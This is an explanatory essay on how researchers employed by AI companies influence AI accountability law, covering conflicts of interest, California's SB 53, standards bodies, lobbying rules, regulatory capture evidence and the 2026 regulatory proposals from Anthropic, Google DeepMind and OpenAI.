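# Company-employed researchers and the making of AI accountability law

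## How a company researcher's text can become part of the law

Companies that develop artificial intelligence employ researchers, lawyers and engineers who write about how governments should regulate it. They publish papers, draft technical standards and sit on official committees, and some later take jobs in government. Lawmakers read this work, and parts of it end up in rules that require the same companies to test models before release, publish the results and report accidents. Some critics say this practice produces weak rules, while others fear it produces rules so demanding that only large firms can afford to comply. Its defenders answer that few people outside the companies know enough about the most capable models to say what a sensible rule would require.

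### Authors and their interests

A company-affiliated author is someone who works for, or holds a stake in, a firm that the proposed rule would cover. The most obvious example is a staff researcher whose paper lists their employer. The term also includes a consultant whom a developer pays to draft a safety policy, a professor who works part-time in a company laboratory, and a professor who still owns shares in a company they founded. Readers can easily miss the professors' company ties because professors can list only their university on a paper. Who counts also depends on the scope of the rule. An engineer at a small AI firm is company-affiliated if a bill covers all developers, but not if it covers only the largest.

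Company and university researchers in the field often write papers together. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) classified author affiliations in 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Nearly 28% of the papers had at least one author with a company affiliation, and in 2024 the share was above a third. Of the papers with a company author, only about one in ten had company authors alone. The papers are mostly technical and the count includes any for-profit company, so these figures don't measure company authorship in policy writing.

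Such ties create conflicts of interest, a term that is less of an accusation than it sounds. The usual definition comes from medicine, where ties between researchers and drug companies are widespread. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines the term as a situation in which a secondary interest might unduly influence someone's professional judgement about a primary interest. The primary interest is the purpose of the work, such as the welfare of patients or, for someone advising a legislature, an honest account of what a rule should require. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure, though it is not necessarily more corrupting than the others.

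On this definition, a conflict of interest is a tie that could make a person's judgement less reliable, whether or not it does. Suppose a salaried researcher at an AI developer recommends that outsiders test every model before release, at the developer's expense. The researcher has a conflict of interest because the salary is a reason to recommend something cheaper, even though the advice goes against the employer's interest. To show bias, one would have to compare what company-employed researchers write with what others write.

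The National Academies give two reasons for not simply asking what an author's motives were. Outsiders can rarely establish motives, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Many of the people affected by the work cannot judge it, and experts who can may do so only after the damage is done. It is therefore not enough to judge the work and ignore the pay, as some professionals suggest. Motives are also hard to establish in AI policy. Heymans and Heyman (2024), in *Identifying stakeholder motivations in normative AI governance*, note that scholars have alleged political motives behind AI guidelines without a robust research method to substantiate the allegation. A conflict of interest is a reason to check a text more carefully, but it does not establish that anything is wrong with the text.

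### Four routes from text to rule

The loosest connection is a published paper whose ideas a legislator borrows, which can happen without anyone appointing the author or even speaking to them. "Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 paper co-written by OpenAI staff, used the term "frontier AI" for highly capable models, and in 2025 California passed SB 53, a statute on "frontier models" and "frontier developers". A shared word is weak evidence of borrowing, and a legislator's statement naming the source is stronger. According to a California Senate press release, several developers in the state had designed their own safety practices, and SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments".

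Employees of companies also sit on the committees that write technical standards. A standard sets out in detail how to do something, such as test a system or record its faults, and the specialists who write it often do so on their employers' time. In Europe, the committee for the EU's AI Act is JTC 21, a joint body of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, and its members include company engineers. An engineer who proposes the wording of a clause on testing influences what firms will later do. Members can also influence the outcome by slowing the committee's work. A single policy expert interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, suggested that some companies might be delaying AI standards work on purpose.

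Researchers can influence law more directly by serving on an official drafting or advisory group. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models, and asked three scholars to lead a working group on what the state should do instead. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out the following June. It set out eight principles and took no position on any particular bill. By September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had described SB 53 in its analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, as a bill that "seeks to implement the report's recommendations".

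The law borrows some of the report's language word for word. For example, in the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature finds that policymakers can "protect consumers, leverage industry expertise, and recognize leading safety practices".

Nobody signed the California report as a company employee. Its title page lists universities and a policy institute "for identification purposes only", which leaves open whether any contributor also had another post or held shares in a company. The case still shows how far an advisory text can influence the law, and a company researcher with a seat on such a group would have the same influence. Contributors' affiliations can also change after a report is published. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the report's three leaders, was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for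 International Peace. In August 2026, after the report came out, the AI developer Anthropic made him its first chief global affairs officer (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*). The same text signed today would therefore have a company-affiliated author.

Researchers also move in the other direction, from companies into government. Jade Leung worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, partly as governance lead, according to Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). GovAI's *Jade Leung* lists "Frontier AI Regulation" among Leung's publications. Leung later became chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) announced an additional role with a direct line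 to the Prime Minister. Most recently, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) named Leung the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. AISI has also said that its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

An official who has left a company and sold any shares is no longer a company-affiliated author, but still has the knowledge and habits of thought acquired there. Politics can also keep former company researchers out of government jobs. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run its centre for testing AI models. Accounts of what followed differ slightly. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, wrote that the department chose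 someone else while Burns was still being onboarded. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* says the administration pushed Burns out after four days because of ties to Anthropic.

### Where lobbying begins

One person can both lobby officials to adopt, change or drop a rule and, as an author, supply its words or ideas. American federal law treats these activities differently, which affects what the public gets to see.

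The U.S. Senate's *Definitions* page carries the relevant part of the Lobbying Disclosure Act. A "lobbying contact" is a communication, on a client's behalf, to a member of Congress, to congressional staff or to an executive official in one of the listed posts, about legislation, regulations, executive orders or other federal policy. The Act then exempts a good deal:

- speeches, articles and other material that the author makes available to the public
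- testimony to a congressional committee
- written comments in a public proceeding
- anything a member says in the course of work on a federal advisory committee
- communications by public officials in their official capacity

Communicating with a private standards committee is not a lobbying contact, because the committee's members are not covered officials. A company researcher can also present a proposal to lawmakers in a paper, repeat it in testimony and file it as a public comment without making a lobbying contact.

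"Lobbying activities" also include research, if the person doing it intends it at the time for use in lobbying contacts. A researcher who writes a paper on model testing for a journal is not lobbying, but a colleague who takes it to a senator's office on the company's behalf is. If the company ordered the paper for that meeting, the research was a lobbying activity from the start, even if the text is the same.

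### Kinds of rule

The effect of an author's words depends on the kind of document they enter. A statute, which is a law that a legislature passes, binds everyone it covers until the legislature changes it, a court strikes it down or a higher law overrides it. Under SB 53, a California statute, the state's Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation.

An executive order is an instruction from a president or governor to the government's own agencies. It binds those agencies and affects companies mainly through powers the agencies already have. In his 2023 order on AI, for example, Newsom told California's agencies to review what they could do under existing law. Executive orders are also easy to rescind. Bommasani and colleagues describe Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's main order on AI, as "since-rescinded".

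The EU's code of practice is a voluntary document that tells providers of general-purpose AI models how they can meet their duties under the AI Act. A provider may decline to sign it, but must then show some other way of meeting those duties. Technical standards are also voluntary, but a firm that follows a harmonised standard, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is presumed to comply with EU law. A firm that uses another method must prove that it is good enough, which gives firms a strong reason to follow the standard.

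Unenforceable promises are at the bottom of the scale. Heymans and Heyman write that non-binding documents are easy to update as the technology changes, but that some organisations disregard them. American federal policy has relied heavily on this end of the scale. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a mix of voluntary frameworks, executive actions and interventions aimed at single companies, outside the formal rulemaking process. In September 2026 President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

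A statute can also make a company's own document enforceable. SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Company staff write the framework, and the version of SB 53 in AGORA penalises a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The company may still amend the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

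### Capture and stringency

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. For Wei and colleagues, it requires both a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and industry influence that brought it about. A bad rule that officials devised without industry influence is therefore not capture, and neither is a good rule that a company employee drafted. Many commentators on AI use the term more narrowly, to mean established firms seeking regulation that keeps newcomers out, as the economist George Stigler described in 1971. Later scholars extended the term to rules that industry has weakened, and this wider sense is more useful here.

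People can agree on who wrote a rule and still disagree about whether it is a case of capture, because they may have different ideas of the public interest. In early 2024 Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts and asked what regulation ought to achieve. The answers included 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, and other goals included innovation, privacy, competitiveness and legal certainty.

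Stringency, meaning how demanding a rule is, is easier to assess because most of it is in the text, and assessing it takes five questions. Suppose a country requires developers to test powerful AI models for dangerous capabilities before release. Here are two possible versions of this made-up rule, both of which use a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which the rule applies to a model.

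| Question | Strict version | Lax version |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Only developers above 10²⁷ operations with yearly revenue over $10 billion |
| What must they do? | Run a fixed list of tests and hold back a model that fails | Describe their own approach to testing and follow it "where practicable" |
| Who checks? | An outside tester whom the regulator chooses, with full access to the model | The developer, in a signed yearly statement |
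| What is made public? | Full results, with cuts only where the regulator agrees | A summary, with cuts wherever the developer sees a trade secret |
| What does a breach cost? | Up to 3% of yearly revenue, and no release until the fault is fixed | Up to $1 million |

If a developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion releases a model above both thresholds without testing it, the strict version exposes it to a fine of up to $600 million and takes the model off the market. Under the lax version, the fine is at most $1 million, or about 26 minutes of revenue. For a developer with a model at 10²⁶ operations and revenue of $200 million, only the strict version applies, whatever the other four rows contain.

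Real rules tend to mix strict and lax answers, and one lax answer can undo several strict ones. If a rule follows the strict version but lets the developer grade its own tests, it still has the fixed list and the large fine, but the regulator will seldom hear of a failed test. Raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ changes only one digit and leaves the duties intact, but it could exempt nearly everyone the rule was meant for. Comparing rules by their number of strict answers would miss these effects, so the five answers have to be considered together.

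A stricter rule does not automatically serve the public better either. Its fixed list may require the wrong tests, and if only three firms in the world can pay for the outside tester, the rule starts to resemble the kind Stigler described, which mainly benefits the industry it regulates.

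## The case that company authors weaken accountability rules

A rule that makes an AI developer test its models, publish the results and pay for failures costs the developer money and can produce evidence for lawsuits against it. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer milder rules, and critics of company authorship think this preference influences what developers' employees write. Even if those employees are honest, their employer decides whom to hire, which findings to release and who may see the data, so lawmakers can end up with one-sided evidence.

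Critics argue that companies influence what the public knows about the harms of their products, and that lawmakers then write weaker rules because they know too little or have heard mainly one side. Critics have far more evidence for the first claim than for the second.

### The tobacco comparison

Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compare large technology firms with twentieth-century tobacco companies. In 1954, after the public learned of reports linking smoking to lung cancer, the tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers promising to cooperate closely with those who protect public health. They also set up a body, later named the Council for Tobacco Research, to fund studies by independent scientists. By 1986 the council had provided more than $130 million, and the research it supported had produced nearly 2,600 published papers.

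Those figures were accurate, but most of the money went to research that had nothing to do with the health effects of smoking. Lawyers usually chose the projects, and they turned down any proposal that acknowledged nicotine was addictive. They preferred work that blamed lung cancer on something other than smoking, such as keeping birds as pets. The grants were also useful in court. Jurors at a 1990 trial in Mississippi saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the council supported.

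Abdalla and Abdalla use this history to identify four aims that a company can pursue by funding academics, and they check whether technology firms pursue each one.

| Aim | Tobacco companies | Technology companies |
|---|---|---|
| Look responsible | Used research grants as proof of good faith | Helped found the Partnership on AI in 2016; the rights group Access Now later left, having seen no change in the firms' attitude |
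| Influence universities and events | Imperial Tobacco stopped funding a Toronto law conference after students helped bring charges over a cigarette sale to a minor | From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the ethics workshops at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had an organiser with ties to a large technology firm |
| Steer research questions | Refused to fund work on the dangers of smoking | Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" |
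| Find friendly academics | Philip Morris sought European scientists without tobacco ties to testify against rules on second-hand smoke | Google's Eric Schmidt cited a Google-funded paper to Congress without mentioning the funding |

"The Grey Hoodie Project" also tried to measure how many academics who study AI ethics have ties to large technology firms. It used public CVs to identify 49 computer science faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley who had published on AI ethics or fairness since 2015. Of the 33 whose funding history could be determined, 19 (58%) had received a grant or award from a large technology firm. The number rose to 32 (97%) after adding those who had received graduate funding from such a firm or had worked for one, including as interns.

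The 97% is probably too high, because it leaves out the 16 people whose CVs said too little, and one old internship is enough for a "yes" while a "no" takes a fairly complete CV. Ethics researchers were no more likely than other AI faculty to have received direct funding. The share was 58% both among them and in the wider group (48 of 83). The firms seem to have funded AI research in general, with ethicists included as part of it. The count doesn't show that the money changed what anyone wrote, and Abdalla and Abdalla say they do not mean to question individual researchers' integrity.

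The comparison between the technology and tobacco industries is strongest on timing and method. Both increased their spending on academic work when public opinion turned against them and legislation became more likely, then cited that spending as evidence of good intentions. The comparison is weaker on motive. Historians know what the tobacco companies intended because lawsuits made their internal files public. Abdalla and Abdalla had no such files from technology firms and expressly decline to claim that those firms set out to influence academia. They concede that most people think technology firms have done more good than harm, and that a death from smoking is easier to demonstrate than damage from an algorithm. They also admit that, because early readers could not see how funding might sway research, they chose tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, which may get people's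 attention but is not evidence about AI companies.

Tobacco companies publicly disputed that their product was harmful, whereas the OpenAI staff who co-wrote "Frontier AI Regulation" warned of risks to public safety. Warnings about one danger may distract from another, but distraction is a different tactic from denial, and a critic would need separate evidence for it.

Some internal files have become public since 2021. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google liable for harming a young user and awarded $6 million, in the first of thousands of such lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* (2026). A lawyer for the plaintiff told The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) that no jury had seen such internal documents before, which the lawyer believes "prove these companies chose profits over children". Both companies disagreed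 with the verdict. In October the philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor wrote about further court documents on Meta's efforts "to control the scientific narrative" (*It's now official, tech is the new tobacco*, 2026).

These files concern social media and children, so they supply the missing evidence only for a neighbouring industry. Similar files about AI developers may follow. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that Florida has sued OpenAI and that the chatbot company Character.AI has settled claims against it. Guest (2026), in *We've been here before!*, already finds much to suggest that AI companies are "knowingly misleading us". Nobody has yet produced internal documents showing that they have done so in the drafting of AI rules.

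### How honest research can still mislead

A more careful version of the argument does not depend on bad motives. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe several ways a company can distort scientific knowledge about its products, and they stress that none of these typically involves fraud. Most of their examples come from social media, and many involve Meta.

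The simplest way for a company to weaken accountability rules is to withhold a finding. A company often notices a problem with its product before anyone else, because it makes the product, deals with the customers and, if it is a technology company, routinely collects data on its users. If the problem would be expensive to fix, the company has a reason to keep quiet about it, and its scientists usually work under confidentiality agreements and need approval to publish. Exxon had accurate forecasts of global warming in the late 1970s and did not disclose them. More recently, four Meta employees gave Congress documents to support their allegation that the company had suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality. They also said that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect some of the data. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect the privacy of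 minors.

A company that publishes research can pick the flattering results. In 2023 Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned a number of key accounts at once. But the bans followed a surge in hate speech during the protests of 2020, and hate speech then declined across all platforms, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper in which Facebook describes an attempt that failed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company tried other measures that failed before the bans appeared to work.

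Researchers designing a study also choose how unlikely a result must be under pure chance before they call it significant. A 2010 Facebook study that looked for benefits to users' well-being accepted results that chance alone would produce up to 10% of the time. A later study by Meta and university researchers found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform before the 2020 US election. Chance would produce a result like that about 1.5% of the time. After the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, that figure rose to 7.6%, and they did not count the effect as significant, although it would have met the 2010 study's standard.

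This example is less damning than it looks. Correcting for many tests is good practice, and largely different teams published the two studies fourteen years apart, so changing scientific habits may explain the difference. The example still shows that a study's findings can depend heavily on a choice that few readers of a summary would notice.

A company can influence research just as quietly by funding academics whose methods or opinions already suit it and leaving them alone. The money leads to publications and promotions, and their approach spreads as they become editors and reviewers. Something like this happened in cardiology. Drug makers funded scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective, and many of those scientists became prominent. A company can also pay for sound research on another cause of a harm its products contribute to,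 as Coca-Cola did when it funded work on obesity and lack of exercise.

Independent researchers could correct much of this if they had the data. The critics' case is stronger here than the tobacco comparison implies, because doctors could study smokers without a cigarette company's permission, while outsiders studying a platform's effects on its users often depend on the platform. Most social media companies have closed or restricted the data access they once gave researchers, and X told some academics to delete the data they had or pay $42,000 a month.

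Companies can also attach conditions to their cooperation. In the 2020 election project, every experimental design needed Meta's approval, an arrangement the project's independent observer called "independence by permission". Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which reduced such content during the study period. Bak-Coleman and colleagues liken this to fitting filters on factories only while someone is measuring the pollution.

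A hypothetical case shows how the same steps could weaken an AI rule. A developer runs ten tests of whether its model can help with cyberattacks, and the model looks dangerous on three. The developer publishes only the results of the other seven. A professor who already favored tests of that type receives a grant from the developer and writes a paper recommending them. A company engineer who knows only the published work proposes the seven tests to a standards committee, and no outsider has enough access to the model to object. The committee adopts them, and although nobody has lied, the developer is now legally required to run tests that its model already passes.

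Bak-Coleman and colleagues wrote an opinion article and chose examples to illustrate each point, so their list doesn't show how often such things happen. University scientists also leave disappointing results unpublished, and only a comparison of the two groups could show whether companies do it more. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), a follow-up, counts undisclosed ties in that field. In the opinion article, Bak-Coleman and colleagues also reject an "absolute firewall" between industry and academia, because collaboration can give academics data they would otherwise never see.

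### What the experts told Wei and colleagues

The critics' most direct evidence about AI policy comes from people who watch it being made. In 17 interviews, Wei and colleagues showed experts a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI. The most common answers were agenda-setting (15 interviews), advocacy (13), academic capture (10), information management (9), status (7) and media capture (7).

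Of these, advocacy is mostly lobbying, but several of the others can work through what company employees write. Agenda-setting means getting policymakers to discuss the problems and remedies the industry prefers. An executive at an American think tank worried that companies were doing this when they published their own safety policies. Information management is the selective release of facts. One interviewee gave the example of OpenAI, which disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Academic capture is influence over university research. A former congressional staffer said, much as Bak-Coleman and colleagues do, that companies can support people who already agree with them instead of paying anyone to change their mind. Status includes the deference officials show to people who build AI systems.

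The same former staffer thought companies liked to move an argument into technical detail, where they have the advantage. Arguing with them there is like disputing a military strategy with the army using the army's own statistics. This matters for authorship because lawmakers want technical detail from company researchers.

Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all, and only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors. For example, interviewees said companies had tried to raise the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act, so that fewer models would count as advanced, and to move duties from the firms that develop general-purpose models to the firms that use them.

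These are opinions, though from well-placed people. The interviewers supplied the list of channels, which made experts more likely to mention each one. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, and they excluded influence that might benefit the public. In early 2024, 15 of the 17 experts thought agenda-setting was important, but that count doesn't measure how much agenda-setting changed any rule. Most of the interviewees did not believe that American AI policy was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against concluding that it was.

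In one version of the information argument, some scholars fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) has since tested this, using language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 American federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from universities had 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, and those from civil society organisations had 2.3 times as many. For citations of research articles, universities' comments had about eight times as many as businesses' comments.

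That finding counts against the idea of a flood of information, at least in public comments, and fits the interviews, in which only one expert mentioned information overload. It doesn't ease the worry about buried findings, since a company that withholds its evidence will also cite little. The business category also includes companies of every kind and excludes trade associations, which cited more than individual firms did, especially laws and government documents. Perhaps firms leave the citing to their associations.

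### What a hundred news articles contain

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest claim, that industry and governments together are capturing AI regulation and that policymakers should treat this as an emergency. It groups 27 mechanisms of capture into five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence on knowledge and public debate. Some mechanisms concern authorship directly, such as companies taking part in drafting rules without a clear legal mandate and industry consortia setting standards.

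The researchers then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from articles that members of the group had collected and shared. For the other 75, they searched Google News for coverage around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They narrowed the 24,629 results to Reuters stories and filtered those by words in the title, which left 683. They then picked out 181 that looked relevant and sampled 75 of them across the three periods in which the events fell.

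Two people separately recorded the mechanisms they saw in each article, then discussed their differences and agreed on a final list of 249 instances. The most common categories were influence on knowledge and debate, and evasion of the law, which covers breaches and disputed readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. About half of the articles also contained an argument that the researchers regard as a justification for capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or that it is red tape (15).

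The coding was not very reliable. Before their discussion, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They reached agreement by discussion, but another pair of readers might have agreed on different answers.

The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles Birhane and colleagues collected themselves and in 3% of the Reuters stories. The revolving door, in which people move between government and the companies it regulates, appeared in 24% and 5%. The group's own collection came from stories about AI regulation that had caught their attention, so a high rate there is unsurprising. The Reuters sample is better, but journalists of any kind favour stories about conflict. They will report that a minister owns shares in an AI company, but hardly ever that a company engineer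 spent a year on a committee improving a clause about record-keeping.

Some of the categories are broad as well. A company that breaks copyright law may deserve a penalty, but breaking a rule does not change it, so this would not be capture under Wei and colleagues' definition. The list also includes governments that adopt the industry's framing of an issue while dismissing others, and a reader can't easily tell from a news story whether an official gave in to pressure or found the argument convincing. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, so it is most useful as a list of tactics to look for.

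### What should follow if the critics are right

If company authors weaken rules, then rules should be laxer, other things being equal, when those authors supply more of the text and supporting evidence. The mechanisms also suggest that companies that prefer to keep findings and data to themselves would push hardest to loosen requirements on who does the checking and what is made public. The interviews also point to attempts to narrow who is covered.

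Successive drafts of a single rule are better evidence of whether company authors weaken rules than a comparison of different rules by their number of company authors. Companies have most reason to take part when a strict rule is likely, so a rule with many company authors might be strict despite their efforts. A government that already wants light regulation may also invite more company authors, but it would have passed a lax rule without them. Drafts are especially useful when a record shows who proposed each change. Critics already point to the EU's code of practice, which Birhane and colleagues describe as diluted at every stage of drafting.

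Even if a draft moves towards the companies' wishes, company authors may not be the cause. A clause may become softer because an employee on the committee rewrote it or because an executive called a minister, and only the first is an effect of authorship. Officials may also have wanted the change for their own reasons. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter for the point that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture. The opposite result would be easier to interpret. If a rule became stricter as company employees wrote more of it, that would count strongly against the critics' account, unless the added strictness fell mainly on those companies' rivals.

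## The case that large firms favour rules their rivals cannot meet

A company can profit from a strict rule if the rule costs its rivals more. Some critics therefore suspect company authors of asking for too much, by demanding tests and audits that their employers can afford and smaller developers cannot. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former AI adviser, regularly makes this charge against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, describes his claim that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source models as competitors.

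### What a fixed cost does to a small firm

Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. It works best through fixed costs, which are the same whatever a firm's size. Suppose a rule makes every developer of a powerful model spend $20 million a year on tests, an outside audit and staff to write the reports. In August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, according to a Bloomberg story that Kahn cites. Complying would cost Anthropic 0.03% of that. A developer with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%, which could easily exceed its profit.

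The rule still costs the large firm $20 million, so the firm needs some gain to make it worth asking for. If the small developer closes, half of its revenue moves to the large firm, and half of that revenue is profit, the large firm earns an extra $25 million a year and comes out $5 million ahead. If ten such rivals close, it earns an extra $250 million, and its compliance cost is still $20 million. A firm that already runs the tests voluntarily pays almost nothing extra to comply.

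The result depends on the kind of cost, since a fine of 3% of revenue takes the same share from both firms and gives the large one no advantage. The small developer's customers might also switch to a free model, in which case the large firm would have paid and gained nothing. Revenue can also understate what a start-up can afford, because investors often cover its costs for years.

### Three proposals from the summer of 2026

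Within about five weeks, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published a plan for regulating the most capable models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published first, in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models to aeroplanes and wants them regulated much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft safety in America. A qualified outsider would test each model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk.

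Anthropic (2026) published the details as its *Advanced AI Framework*, which would give the government less power than the comparison with the FAA suggests. Developers would hire their own evaluators, although an agency could rate the evaluators and assign the best ones at random. The framework presents the power to block models as a set of options for lawmakers, who "could begin with a lighter-touch model". Under one optional safeguard, the agency could act only if the required reports or evaluation were missing or inadequate, or if the developer or evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could not act on its own judgement that a model was dangerous.

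Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, followed in July with *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It proposes a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers, is funded by them and operates under federal supervision. Developers would at first submit frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to enter the US market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis wants most of the board to be independent, with other seats for industry, government and open-source representatives.

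Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an international AI forum in the Financial Times on 1 July. It would set standards, analyse risks and offer the technology to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). One of his models for the forum is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the forum would certify both countries and companies.

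| Question | Amodei and Anthropic | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Any developer whose model scores high enough on the body's benchmarks, open or closed, American or foreign | Countries and companies that take part |
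| What must they do? | Test for the four risks, follow a published safety framework, secure their models and report serious incidents within 15 days | Nothing at first; later, pass the body's tests before release in the US | Follow the forum's standards, which do not exist yet |
| Who checks? | An independent evaluator, with a government agency above it | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | A forum of government representatives, independent experts and others |
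| What is made public? | The framework, test summaries, a risk report every six months and the evaluator's review, with cuts for trade secrets and security | Model cards, which the body would encourage | Unclear; the forum would provide "expert and impartial analysis" |
| What does a breach cost? | Fines that grow with global revenue, and possibly a ban on new releases | Nothing at first; later, exclusion from the US market | Loss of access to the technology; enforcement is otherwise open |

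Anthropic's plan would be the strictest at first, because its duties and fines would be binding and the evaluator could publish criticism. Hassabis's could become stricter if the tests were made compulsory, but until then a developer could ignore them without penalty. Nobody can judge how strict Altman's is until someone writes the standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that governments should take up the offer only if they and civil society help write the standards and the results are enforceable.

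OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could only recommend changes, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Outside auditors would check large developers every year, and federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

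Under Anthropic's plan, the developer with $100 million in revenue pays nothing unless it spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. For a firm just above the revenue line, with $600 million, the $20 million from the example is 3.3% of revenue, more than a hundred times Anthropic's share. Hassabis's plan exempts models below the frontier but has no revenue threshold, so a start-up with a good enough model would face the same tests as Google. A membership fee would make that harder for the start-up if it were flat rather than based on revenue.

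Altman's forum would give countries access to frontier models, which OpenAI sells, as a reward for following the rules. A country could therefore become OpenAI's customer by joining, and would have less reason to join if it could download a similar model for free.

### The dispute over open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download, change and run it. Its developer may be unable to meet some duties, however much it spends. Anthropic's framework would let an agency, in extreme cases, order a developer to restrict a model already in use. A developer can do this with a closed model on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

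The framework also considers a model's safeguards when judging its danger. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that users can often remove an open-weight model's safeguards easily. A careful evaluator would therefore give those safeguards little credit, and an open model could fail where an equally capable closed model passed. That may be the right result, since the open model is easier to misuse, but it would also remove a competitor.

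Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading ones trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. The same month, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models and was free to download.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, a November report for Tom's Hardware, writes that large American developers are warning of danger "just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial edge". The report suggests that safety legislation may be a convenient way to control the market.

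The coincidence is a reason for suspicion but weak evidence of motive. OpenAI staff were already proposing rules for frontier models in 2023, before Chinese models were serious competitors, and Anthropic supported California's SB 53 in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI both published their American plans the month before Kimi K3 came out, but Chinese developers were already catching up by then, so the timing doesn't rule out that motive.

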